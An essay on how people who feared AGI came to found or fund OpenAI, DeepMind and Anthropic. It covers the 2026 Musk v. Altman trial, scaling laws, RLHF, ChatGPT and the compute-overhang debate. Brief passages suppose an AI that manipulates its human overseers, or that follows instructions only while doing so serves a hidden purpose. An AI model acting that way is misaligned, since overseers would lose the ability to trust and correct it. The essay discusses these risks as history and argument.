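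Altman had argued in the launch interview that many AIs would stop an occasional "Dr. Evil", just as the good majority of humans keeps the bad ones in check. Alexander replied that if Dr. Evil could *use* a superintelligence at all, we should cry tears of joy. He meant that controlling a superintelligence is the hard part, and that OpenAI's founders were arguing over who should control it before anyone had built a way to do so.

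On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded the other founders an email from someone whose name is redacted in the court file. The writer warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world, and linked to Alexander's essay. Ilya Sutskever, the leading researcher whom Musk had recruited from Google, replied within the hour. He restated Alexander's argument accurately and said that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, he wrote, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup".

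So three weeks after the launch, the founders had privately accepted much of the objection to their public plan. It is to their credit that they listened, but they were less than candid, since outsiders were still praising or attacking them for a policy they expected to drop. Nor did their change of mind address Alexander's other worry, the race itself. A secretive OpenAI would no longer hand its discoveries to careless people, but it would still be competing with DeepMind.

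Others welcomed OpenAI. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, treated its founding as good news in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Open Philanthropy made its large grant to OpenAI, and Karnofsky, who joined the board, wanted it to stay a nonprofit. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, passed on Altman's report that Karnofsky "was irked by the move to for-profit" and might give more if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million.

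People who feared AI disagreed about OpenAI at the time, and later critics who treat them as a single group miss this. Some objected within days, and Yudkowsky later condemned the launch. Others gave OpenAI money, a board member and the benefit of their reputations.

### Who would be the dictator?

DeepMind's progress alarmed Musk, who seemed to fear that company in particular. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote in February 2016. He thought it would be terrible if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought there was probably more than a 10 percent chance that it would create "a deep mind" within two or three years. That December, according to Field, he worried that making OpenAI a nonprofit had been a mistake because it lowered the sense of urgency. By July 2017 he was also worried that China would take whatever OpenAI developed.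 Brockman agreed, and sketched a path from nonprofit to for-profit to "government project", with question marks for the date.

Readers of the emails have wondered why the founders feared Hassabis in particular. One likely reason is his own version of the remedy claim, which involved a secluded group of elite scientists. If Musk had heard him describe it, he might well have called it a philosophy of one mind ruling the world. Hassabis's belief in the remedy claim may therefore have helped to start OpenAI indirectly, by frightening people who didn't trust him.

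The founders soon began to have the same fear about one another. In 2017 Sutskever concluded that progress depended on very large experiments. He wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and guessed that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI says it realised that year that it would need billions of dollars for computing, and the founders began to negotiate the creation of a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and, in his words, "unequivocally" wanted initial control.

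On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his "primary motivation" and why he cared so much about being chief executive. They also admitted that the thought of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their own decisions. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

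Bostrom had listed this danger in 2002 but offered no way to pick a trustworthy group. In 2017, the four people running OpenAI could not agree that any one of them was trustworthy.

### "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies"

In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that evening with a plan for custom hardware, a massive data centre, and a staff that would grow from about 40 at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. In the same email he called for more work on safety. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, adding that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race.

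Critics and admirers can both quote this email. Brockman put the line about everyone dying under the heading "Moral high ground", which he described as OpenAI's "biggest tool", so he clearly saw that a reputation for safety was useful. On the other hand, he was telling the founder who most wanted to beat Google that winning wasn't enough. He also believed that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in outline, within three years, which made it much easier to reconcile the warning with the data centre.

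Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, wrote the same night that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google but kept publishing its research, it might be "making things worse", because Google could copy every advance and use it on a larger scale. He proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla and using Tesla's profits to compete. Hoffman had criticised OpenAI's publishing from outside the organisation a year earlier.

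Musk left the board that February. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, OpenAI researcher Josh Achiam testified that at a meeting about the departure, Musk gave staff the impression that he wanted to build AGI very fast because someone else might do the wrong thing with it. Achiam told him that this sounded reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Achiam isn't a neutral witness, since he has a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million, but his account of Musk's reasoning fits Musk's emails.

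In April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project with good values that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. We would expect this promise from founders who had entered the race only because they distrusted their competitors, though OpenAI left the details to be settled case by case. OpenAI also argued in the draft that it had to be at the cutting edge, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This is the permission argument, and within two years it helped to justify GPT-3.

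### What they said in court

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a charity, and asked the court to remove them and award enormous damages. OpenAI said that he had lost a struggle for control and now wanted to hurt a competitor.

Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all". He wanted a future like *Star Trek*, not *The Terminator*, which is a short version of the danger-and-remedy framing. In SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*, he says he wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent". He also argued that people building AGI should be free from pressure to make a profit. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether Musk's own for-profit company, xAI, therefore posed a safety risk. Musk said yes, according to Bloomberg's *Musk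 Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

Altman put more weight on control than on extinction. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports his testimony that part of the reason for starting OpenAI was that no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". This fits his 2015 emails, but it was also convenient, because it cast Musk's demand for control as the real betrayal. Altman recalled a "hair-raising" moment when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, and Musk said that perhaps it should pass to his children.

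Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, testified as Musk's expert witness at $5,000 an hour. He said that whichever company developed AGI first would have a large and growing advantage, and that the winner-take-all struggle itself threatened humanity. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* describes his pre-trial deposition in December 2025, in which he said Hassabis had told him the companies were in a race "they couldn't pull out of". He also thought people would accept an extinction risk of about one in 100 million a year, and that nothing the companies' leaders said gave any reason to think the actual risk was close to that. Russell's evidence concerns how the race works now, and he wasn't present when the founders decided to join it.

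Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers tried to keep arguments about human extinction out of the case. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers. When Musk's lawyer insisted that we could all die, she called it ironic that Musk was creating a company "in the exact space", as TechRadar's *‘This is a real risk, we all could die’* reports.

On 18 May the nine jurors decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, so the court did not rule on what the founders had intended in 2015. Musk said he would appeal.

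### Fear or ambition

Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* quotes Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, asking whether anybody really believes that love of humanity is driving any of this. "It's power," he said. His institute had distributed Musk's $10 million for safety research.

Plenty of evidence supports this view. Altman testified that Musk told him he wanted control only at the beginning, but wouldn't sign a contract saying so (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). Musk's lawyer pointed to a passage in Brockman's private journal about making as much as $1 billion if OpenAI became a for-profit company. In an October 2022 email quoted by Willison (2026), Altman told OpenAI's board that releasing a small model would make it harder for new competitors to raise money. Savitt suggested that Musk worried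 more about safety whenever someone else was in charge.

But most of the evidence of the founders' ambition dates from 2017 or later, when they could see that OpenAI might succeed. Ambition alone explains the founding in 2015 less well. Someone who wanted only money is unlikely to have started a nonprofit, and Musk and Altman both gave it money without receiving shares. Altman had also publicly asked for regulation of the technology before he proposed to build it. The desire for status is a better rival explanation than the desire for money, because being seen to save the world from Google is attractive and a nonprofit fits that image. It can also explain the blog posts, the donations and the early emails about doing good, so it is hard to rule out.

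The power claim, that whoever controls AGI will decide the future, makes fear and ambition difficult to separate. It gives a frightened person and a power-hungry one the same reason to get there first, and both will say that the other contenders can't be trusted. But they should respond differently to an offer to share control. When Sutskever and Brockman offered Musk their equity, their own power and the right to fire them easily, asking only that he not end up with absolute control of AGI, he called it the final straw.

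## Did it shape GPT-3, ChatGPT and Anthropic?

Dario Amodei pushed OpenAI to build GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that led to ChatGPT, then left to found Anthropic. He was arguing about dangerous AI before he worked in the field, so his career is a good case for examining whether worrying about AGI led to building it.

### A conversation in October 2013

On 27 October 2013, Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, met Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser to discuss MIRI's strategy. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the two heads of GiveWell, had called the meeting, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, also attended. Karnofsky began by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told each other that MIRI's strategy was bad. MIRI (2014) published a list of the disagreements. The 62-page transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI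 strategy* (2014), is edited and paraphrased, so its wording may not be exactly what anyone said.

Yudkowsky said civilisation wasn't dealing with the problem of Friendly AI and he didn't expect it to start, so MIRI's mission was "just go do it". Karnofsky thought the problem was far too big for a small team and needed a whole academic field, like string theory. Yudkowsky answered that he couldn't picture a world where everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI but nobody had known how to build an AGI five years earlier. If that is right, the careful builders have to work as a small group and finish first, which is the remedy claim in practice.

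Amodei, who would later head Anthropic, argued in 2013 against people who wanted to build AGI themselves. He doubted that Yudkowsky had unusual skills for the work, and complained that the argument that he did was circular, because all the examples of other people's failings came from Friendly AI, a subject almost nobody had studied. He thought academics would take up the problems if MIRI simply described them in English. He guessed that Google might build a system that could see about as well as a person within ten or twenty years, but he doesn't suggest anywhere in the transcript that people who fear AGI should build it.

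Amodei was also more hopeful than Yudkowsky about governments. He and Karnofsky thought it was fairly easy to rally people behind safety. Amodei mentioned that NASA took asteroids seriously, and he believed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of the dangers. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard. He could imagine famous AI researchers getting $100 million out of politicians by telling them that AI would help against terrorists, but he doubted that anyone could explain Friendly AI to them. Amodei's confidence gave him less reason to found a company than Yudkowsky's gloom would have, so he must have lost some of it later or found other reasons to build.

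Parts of the conversation do point towards OpenAI. Karnofsky wanted to leave the hardest problems until there was better AI to study, because he thought the right laboratory was one "where you're able to poke your AI". Amodei suggested that an AI might stay close to human values by explaining its output step by step and asking people whether the steps made sense. Yudkowsky replied "You're doomed, it will manipulate you" to plans that relied on keeping humans in the loop.

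Amodei also suspected that safety and competence might be correlated, so that many of the AIs capable of ending the world would break down before doing so. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI has to work in order to be safe, but saw no reason to think that was enough.

Amodei had also already heard the argument that faster progress in AI could be dangerous. He and Steinhardt were trying to make science more honest, and he recalled Yudkowsky saying several times that this might do harm, because better science could speed up AI more than Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said this was harder to argue about scientific debate in particular, but that he had lately had mixed feelings about any news of academic growth.

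### Bigger models for the sake of safety

Amodei went to work on AI the following year and joined OpenAI in 2016. That year he was also lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which tried to turn worries about AI into experiments that ordinary machine-learning researchers could do. Around 2018 he wrote a long, unreleased document arguing for what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, which holds, roughly, that fairly simple neural networks become more intelligent with more computing power and data. If so, nobody has to discover how intelligence works before building AGI.

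A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its size is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion and GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion. Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever did most of the work on the first GPT. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo says that Amodei drove the growth in model size that followed and justified it largely as a way to help alignment research.

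Amodei said as much in 2019, when he told Karen Hao in an interview that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough "that we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values". Ngo quotes the interview from Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025). Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher at OpenAI, told Mallaby that he and his colleagues had struggled to get language models to obey instructions until they decided to "just make the language models stronger".

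The argument has some merit, because researchers can't find out whether a model learns values from human feedback if it can't hold a conversation. But it could always justify a bigger model, since at any size there may be some problem that only shows up in a larger one. Amodei told Hao that OpenAI looked for systems that weren't AGI but had some of its difficulties, so that it would be ready for "the bigger leagues". Hao objects that this makes sense only if AGI is coming anyway. She thinks OpenAI's billionaires, its peculiar ideology and Altman's gift for raising money made the race to build huge models possible, and that it couldn't have started anywhere else. Ngo thinks she goes too far, because computing was getting cheaper for everyone.

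Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 V100s, powerful Nvidia data-centre chips. That was twice as many as Sutskever had hoped for in 2017. Ngo understands that Amodei also wanted to lengthen OpenAI's lead over China. That would be a reason to build bigger models even if alignment researchers never worked with them, so it's hard to tell how much the safety argument influenced the decision.

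Fear of AGI alone can't explain the decision, because some people with the same fears disagreed with him. Paul Christiano, one of the most influential alignment researchers at OpenAI, also expected AGI to come from methods much like existing ones, but he thought people could do useful alignment work without waiting for stronger models. Ngo believes that Christiano opposed the scaling inside OpenAI and Irving supported it. Mallaby names Christiano among those whose "aggressive scaling" set off the race, but Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2.

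It may explain why there was so little public resistance. Ngo can find no criticism of OpenAI that Christiano published while he worked there, only an endorsement of its safety team, which Amodei ran. Ngo argues that outsiders respected Christiano and so took his presence as a point in favour of OpenAI's whole strategy. He adds that most alignment researchers at OpenAI, himself included, did no better.

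### A paper that told everyone what to expect

In January 2020 Amodei's team published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, having found that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers increase its size, data or computing power. When they use computing power *C* as efficiently as possible, the error is roughly proportional to *C* raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11 percent and a hundred times cuts it by about 21 percent.

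The gains look small, but they were predictable, so a company considering an expensive training run could now estimate in advance how much better the model would be at predicting text. Ngo says the paper did a lot to persuade academic researchers that AGI was plausible.

Ngo first cited the paper as proof that Amodei wouldn't hold back even something that would obviously speed up AI. Readers then told him that OpenAI had delayed publishing it for about six months, and one had heard from "a well-placed source" that Amodei had opposed publishing it. Ngo withdrew the charge, though he still can't see how the paper came out if the team's leader was against it. The story about Amodei is hearsay. The delay could reflect worry about the pace of AI or a company's wish to keep a useful discovery to itself.

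### How the race reached DeepMind

DeepMind paid little attention to the first GPT models. Hassabis thought a system trained only on language would be limited because it had no contact with the real world. The few people at DeepMind thinking seriously about AGI mostly expected it to come from training agents in virtual worlds.

Then Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind. He couldn't tell his new colleagues about OpenAI's unreleased models, which were already more than ten times the size of GPT-2, but he urged DeepMind to catch up. He wrote a paper called "Language Is Enough", arguing that language contains the knowledge of people who do have contact with the world. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. In the passage that *What just happened?* quotes, Mallaby writes that a race had begun "without DeepMind even realizing it".

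So a safety researcher brought this part of the race to DeepMind. Some people there also argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than agents that learn by trial and error, so speeding up their development would improve safety. They may have been right. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, thinks language models are safer than the likely alternatives, partly because they write out something like their thoughts in words that people can monitor. Ngo replies that people who feared trial-and-error learning should have been slow to add it to language models, but that safety researchers at all three companies went on to add it.

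### What RLHF was for

The technique they added was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The usual recipe for turning a language model into an assistant has five steps:

1. Developers train a model to predict text. If someone asks it a question, it may answer, or it may produce a list of similar questions.
2. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. This is supervised training.
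3. People compare several of the model's answers to the same request and say which they prefer.
4. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those preferences.
5. The language model practises giving answers that the reward model scores highly.

Steps 3 to 5 are RLHF, which is useful because people can often recognise a good answer even when they can't write a rule for one. It resembles Amodei's 2013 suggestion, except that people usually judge the answer rather than each step of an explanation.

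Christiano, Irving and Jan Leike, a DeepMind researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, meant it as a first step toward "scalable oversight", or ways for people to supervise an AI whose work is too difficult for them to check. Christiano proposed building a capable system out of many copies of a model that imitates humans, and Irving proposed having two AIs debate in front of a human judge.

Ngo says the next step mostly didn't happen. He knows of only two more principled attempts at scalable oversight at OpenAI, and neither got very far. This matters for the permission argument, in which safety research is the reason for going ahead. OpenAI built the strong models and trained them with human feedback, but did much less of the further research that these were supposed to make possible.

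### Did RLHF make ChatGPT possible?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It grew faster than any earlier product and drew many billions of dollars into AI. Ngo argues that alignment researchers had a large part in making ChatGPT, and Christiano has defended the work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Part of Ngo's case is that ChatGPT grew out of a project presented as alignment research. In 2021 John Schulman was working at OpenAI on WebGPT, a model that could look things up on the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman arguing that this counted as alignment research, roughly because a model that can check its facts will be more honest. The argument was enough to bring in several researchers who cared about alignment, among them Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders. Someone on the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", and he understands that it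 inherited much of WebGPT's code.

This is about as close as the record comes to showing the permission mechanism. People who cared about alignment joined a project because somebody had given them a safety reason for it, and the project became a product that sped up the race. The reason didn't convince everybody. In a comment on Ngo's post, someone who was on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team at the time said he had argued with the people involved, telling them the point about honesty was obviously no good.

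Ngo also cites an experiment with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF to follow instructions and announced in early 2022. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 itself, which was more than a hundred times larger. This suggests that RLHF can improve a model's answers at least as much as a hundredfold increase in size, so it was probably more than a minor ingredient of ChatGPT.

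Christiano disagrees. He thinks the effect of ChatGPT "would have been very similar" if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues and stopped after step 2.

The famous comparison doesn't separate the benefit of good examples from the benefit of RLHF, because InstructGPT had been through all five steps and plain GPT-3 only the first. The InstructGPT paper describes the larger model as one without fine-tuning on its human data, though Ngo reads the comparison as being with a GPT-3 that had already had supervised training, which would make it a direct test of Christiano's claim. In other comparisons in the paper, which come closer to such a test, supervised training did better than GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, and RLHF did better again. Christiano is therefore right that supervised training gets part of the way, and Ngo is right that RLHF adds something to it.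 These ratings don't show whether the public would have noticed the difference.

Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, raised another problem with the hundredfold figure. OpenAI had trained the small model to please its raters, so their preference for it probably overstates how good it was. OpenAI did check with raters who hadn't supplied any training data, and they had similar preferences, which answers part of the objection. Ngo now accepts that a correction could greatly reduce the number. He instead faults Christiano for a lack of candour, because Christiano had helped to publish a striking result about RLHF and then didn't mention it when he wrote about RLHF's effects.

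The other piece of evidence is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney. Ngo says that Sydney had no RLHF and that its fairly unhinged answers show why ChatGPT needed RLHF. But Sydney also made news worldwide within days of its launch in February 2023, so a rude and unstable chatbot might have started a boom too, though of a different kind.

### Was it a mistake anyway?

Even if RLHF led to ChatGPT sooner, working on it could still have been the right choice. In a comment on Ngo's post, Marks argues that researchers had to try the simple method before the complicated ones. If they had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have known whether the debate was helping or whether all the benefit came from the ordinary human feedback inside it.

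Marks also thinks that progress in alignment will almost inevitably make AI easier to sell, because many of AI's most visible faults as a product are failures to do what people want. This fits Amodei's 2013 suspicion that safety and competence go together. In chatbots they largely do, so a safety technique can speed up the race. Yudkowsky's answer may still hold for more powerful systems, since a machine could follow instructions very well for as long as doing so served some other purpose.

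Readers of Ngo's post recalled that Yudkowsky himself had liked some of this research. He praised a paper on using human feedback to summarise texts because the researchers had expected the method to break down if they pushed it too hard, and had measured how much it did. This surprised Ngo and moved him slightly towards thinking that the work was a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

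### The overhang argument

Christiano had a bolder defence, which is that speeding up AI early can slow it down later.

Suppose that computing gets twice as cheap every two years, and that in 2019 everyone agrees to stop developing language models for four years. By 2023 a dollar buys four times as much computing, and the computing power that has gone unused is the overhang. A company that breaks the agreement can then jump straight to a model that would otherwise have followed a series of smaller ones, and nobody will have had practice with those.

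Unspent money can have the same effect. Christiano wrote that he would much rather live in a world where training the first transformative AI costs $10 billion than one where it costs $1 billion. If no one could ever raise more than $100 billion, developers could then increase their spending tenfold in the first world and a hundredfold in the second. He applied the same idea to RLHF, arguing that without it people would underestimate AI for longer and progress would be more sudden when they found out. He compared low investment in AI agents built on language models to "dry tinder".

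One defender on Ngo's post put the argument more carefully. They conceded that AGI will come sooner, but argued that progress will be slower once AI is nearly dangerous, when governments are paying attention and researchers have relevant systems to study. This gives up years early on to gain months later, and whether that is worthwhile depends on who can use the time. It hurts someone who wants to solve alignment with theory, as Yudkowsky did in 2013, but may help someone who wants an AI to experiment on, as Karnofsky did.

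### Objections to it

The most obvious reply is that work builds on earlier work, so an early start normally means being further along later. The argument only works if something holds progress back afterwards, and the usual candidate is the supply of chips. But the supply of chips depends on demand. Ngo points out that investment in AI made up 39 percent of real economic growth in the United States in the first nine months of 2025, and cites an estimate that five technology companies now spend more on equipment and buildings than the whole world invests in producing oil and natural gas. The success of language models attracted this money. In 2019 it was reasonable to expect chips to get cheaper at the same pace whatever OpenAI did, but that has been much harder to believe since ChatGPT.

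A supporter of the argument answers that the rush for chips would have come whenever the race started, and a later start would have made it steeper. That may be true, but it is inconsistent with the idea that early progress uses up a fixed reserve.

Some researchers now expect AI to start improving its own software very quickly, without needing more chips. If they are right, Ngo says, all the work people did to use up the hardware overhang brought that moment closer. The defender replies that even this kind of takeoff would be slower on fewer chips, so it's still better for it to come early. Someone else answered that the takeoff now looks likely to coincide with the steepest growth in spending on chips, which would make the timing about as bad as possible.

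A reader who had once found the overhang argument "extremely convincing" thought recent events counted against it. He wrote that if the boom in language models had come four years later, the extra improvement in chips wouldn't have made it move much faster.

Altman used the argument too. Ngo remembers him saying in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would help with a possible overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add computing power as fast as possible, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. The episode shows that the argument is convenient for anyone who already wants to go faster, though it doesn't refute Christiano, who wasn't trying to fund chip factories. Nobody who used the argument seems to have said in advance what would change their mind.

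### Anthropic's money

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. That May, the company announced a $124 million funding round led by Jaan Tallinn. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

Yudkowsky's writing had persuaded Tallinn that AGI was dangerous. Tallinn had been only a late and minor investor in DeepMind, but he was the lead backer of Anthropic, which would build towards AGI. Sam Bankman-Fried, another prominent effective altruist, led the second round, $580 million in 2022. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed later that year.

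The early writers' influence on funding is clearer at Anthropic than at DeepMind or OpenAI. But Anthropic may not have needed those particular investors, since its founders had just built GPT-3 and a commercial investor might well have paid for the next model. A commercial investor would probably have wanted a product sooner, so Tallinn's money may have affected what Anthropic did first more than whether it existed. Google and Amazon later invested far more.

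### Why Anthropic said it had to build

Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some serious safety problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on capable models, so a company that wants to solve these problems needs models near the frontier. It admitted that research done for safety could hasten dangerous technology, but thought too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind everyone else's.

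Amodei had used this argument for GPT-2, and it had now become a reason to found a company. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2026 adds the other familiar reason, describing the company's position as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it's better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others.

Neither document bases its case on AGI protecting humanity from every other danger. Amodei came closer to that argument in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he imagines AI defeating most diseases and proposes that democracies use a lead in AI to secure their position in the world. He published it more than three years after Anthropic began, so it is weak evidence of why he started the company.

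Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, shows how closely the company tied safety to building AI. The paper aimed to train an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless, and said that since capable language models now existed, it was "time to tackle alignment directly". Ngo calls this ironic to the point of absurdity, because there was no such assistant to align until Anthropic made one, the predecessor of Claude. He similarly complains that Amodei, by racing on behalf of OpenAI, did a lot to create the problem that he later offered Anthropic as a way to solve.

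The complaint is historically fair, but it doesn't fully answer Anthropic's argument, because people who helped start a race may still have good reasons to try to influence it. Given that history, though, we should ask for more than another promise that careful people will lead.

### What it said about pace

In *Core Views*, Anthropic said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. It also said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before releasing it. ChatGPT came out that November, and Claude followed in March 2023.

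Anthropic gave up a lot by holding Claude back, but this delayed the boom by months at most, because OpenAI, the company Amodei had left, released ChatGPT that same year. Ngo gives Anthropic credit for waiting. One commenter on Ngo's post thinks the decision may have been among the most consequential in the history of AI safety, because otherwise Claude might now be the chatbot everyone uses. Another commenter wishes that Anthropic had gone first.

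None of this amounted to a promise to stay behind the leaders. Ngo writes that Amodei intended Anthropic not to advance the frontier of AI but didn't discuss this in public, and that the company later began to push the frontier. If the intention had been public, employees and outsiders could have asked what had changed. Ngo says no employee publicly resigned over the shift. Because the intention was private, it is equally weak evidence that Anthropic broke its word and that it was ever going to hold back.

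### Three to five months

In 2023 one forum critic estimated that Anthropic's existence had shortened the time until AGI by three to five months. Any such estimate depends on guessing what would have happened without Anthropic. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and built much the same models there. The critic also made the estimate when Claude was new, so it doesn't cover what the company did afterwards.

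Defenders of the company can accept the estimate and still think the lost time was worth it. One of them argued under Ngo's post that the people who end up building AI had better care about the danger. On this view, if everyone who is afraid stays away, the companies will be run by people who aren't, and nobody inside will warn governments, which would be much worse than losing a few months.

Critics reply that this argument counts benefits and costs by different rules. They say the company takes credit for its safety research because nobody else would have done it, but excuses its part in speeding up AI progress because somebody else would have done that anyway. One commenter called this "a kind of accounting fraud". The defender answered that even a laboratory that cared only about safety would have to keep up with the frontier to have any effect.

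The defence also justifies less than people sometimes claim. It might justify having careful people in charge of a leading company, or doing safety research there, without justifying every job that helps the company go faster. Marks, who works at Anthropic and thinks his own research there is worthwhile, wrote that for someone trying to improve the world, speeding up their favourite AI company is "very unlikely" to be the best option. He suggested several places he thought were substantially better, mostly independent research groups or government institutes.

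## Would the race have happened anyway?

The estimate that Anthropic brought AGI three to five months closer takes OpenAI and Google as given. It is harder to say what would have happened without any of the early risk writers, and so perhaps without any of the three companies. People have argued about this for years on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum without settling much, partly because "it would have happened anyway" can mean three things:

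- **Whether:** sooner or later, companies would have raced to build AGI.
- **When:** they would have started at about the same time and got about as far by now.
- **Who:** much the same sort of people would be running the race.

Torres wrote that without the doomers there probably wouldn't be an AGI race "right now at all", which is partly a claim about timing. The usual reply is that somebody was bound to try eventually. Both claims would be true if the race would otherwise have started later, for example in 2032.

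In a LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's origins, one commenter concluded that people worried about AI had helped to create the company, but that something like it would have appeared "at some point regardless", maybe "just on a different timeline". The commenter meant this as a partial defence. But a critic who thinks alignment researchers need another ten years is objecting to exactly that change in timeline.

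### Reasons to think it would have come

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, entered a neural network called AlexNet in an annual contest for recognising objects in photographs. Each program got five guesses per picture. AlexNet missed the right answer about 15 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the best rival entry. The three had trained AlexNet on two graphics cards made for video games.

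In December 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students auctioned their tiny new company, and Google beat Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind with a bid of $44 million. A year later Facebook hired Yann LeCun, who had worked on neural networks since the 1980s, to run a new AI laboratory. In May 2014 Baidu hired Andrew Ng, who had helped to start Google's own neural-network group in 2011. Of the four bidders for Hinton's company, only DeepMind owed anything to the early writers on AI risk. The others had billions of photographs, recordings and web pages, and could make money from machines that understood them.

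Google researchers trying to improve machine translation published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017. According to ZDNET's *Gen AI training costs soar yet risks are poorly measured*, the original model cost around $900 to train, so the idea didn't depend on money from a billionaire who feared extinction.

Other companies were also finding that scale improved results. In January 2017 Google researchers described a language model with up to 137 billion parameters, though it used only a small part of them for any one word. That December a team at Baidu reported that a network's error falls along a predictable curve as its training data grows, two years before Amodei's team at OpenAI published its scaling laws.

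Chips were getting better too, and for a long time gamers paid for much of the improvement. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, calculates that a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 chip buys about 37 times as much performance as it did on the company's P100 in 2016. The price of running a trained model falls even faster. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming falls between fivefold and tenfold a year. Some of that fall comes from competition between AI companies, which would have been weaker in a world less excited about AI. But even a much slower fall would have made language models cheap enough for ordinary office work before long.

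Enthusiasm for AGI is also older than the movement that worries about it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted human-level machines in *Mind Children* in 1988, when Yudkowsky was nine. Ray Kurzweil's forecast sent Legg back to university, and Hassabis had planned to build AI since he was a boy.

The technical half of this case is very strong, but it is mostly about AI in general rather than AGI. A company can make a fortune from translation and photo search without trying to build a machine that can do everything a person can. Meta, formerly Facebook, did not say it was aiming for general intelligence until January 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT came out. The enthusiasts are better evidence that somebody would have aimed at AGI, but in 2010 they had very little money.

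### Reasons to think it wouldn't, or not for years

Hassabis had to give up about half of DeepMind for a couple of million dollars because nobody else would fund the whole plan. Such a low price suggests that AGI was not an obvious investment.

Hardly anyone bet on scaling, either, even among those best placed to do it. Baidu had published its scaling curve but didn't train a model like GPT-3. Google had the transformer, the chips and the money, but it didn't make the bet either. DeepMind's main goal was AGI, but it had little faith in language models. It took a company that both badly wanted AGI and believed in scaling, OpenAI, to spend millions of dollars training a model to predict the next word.

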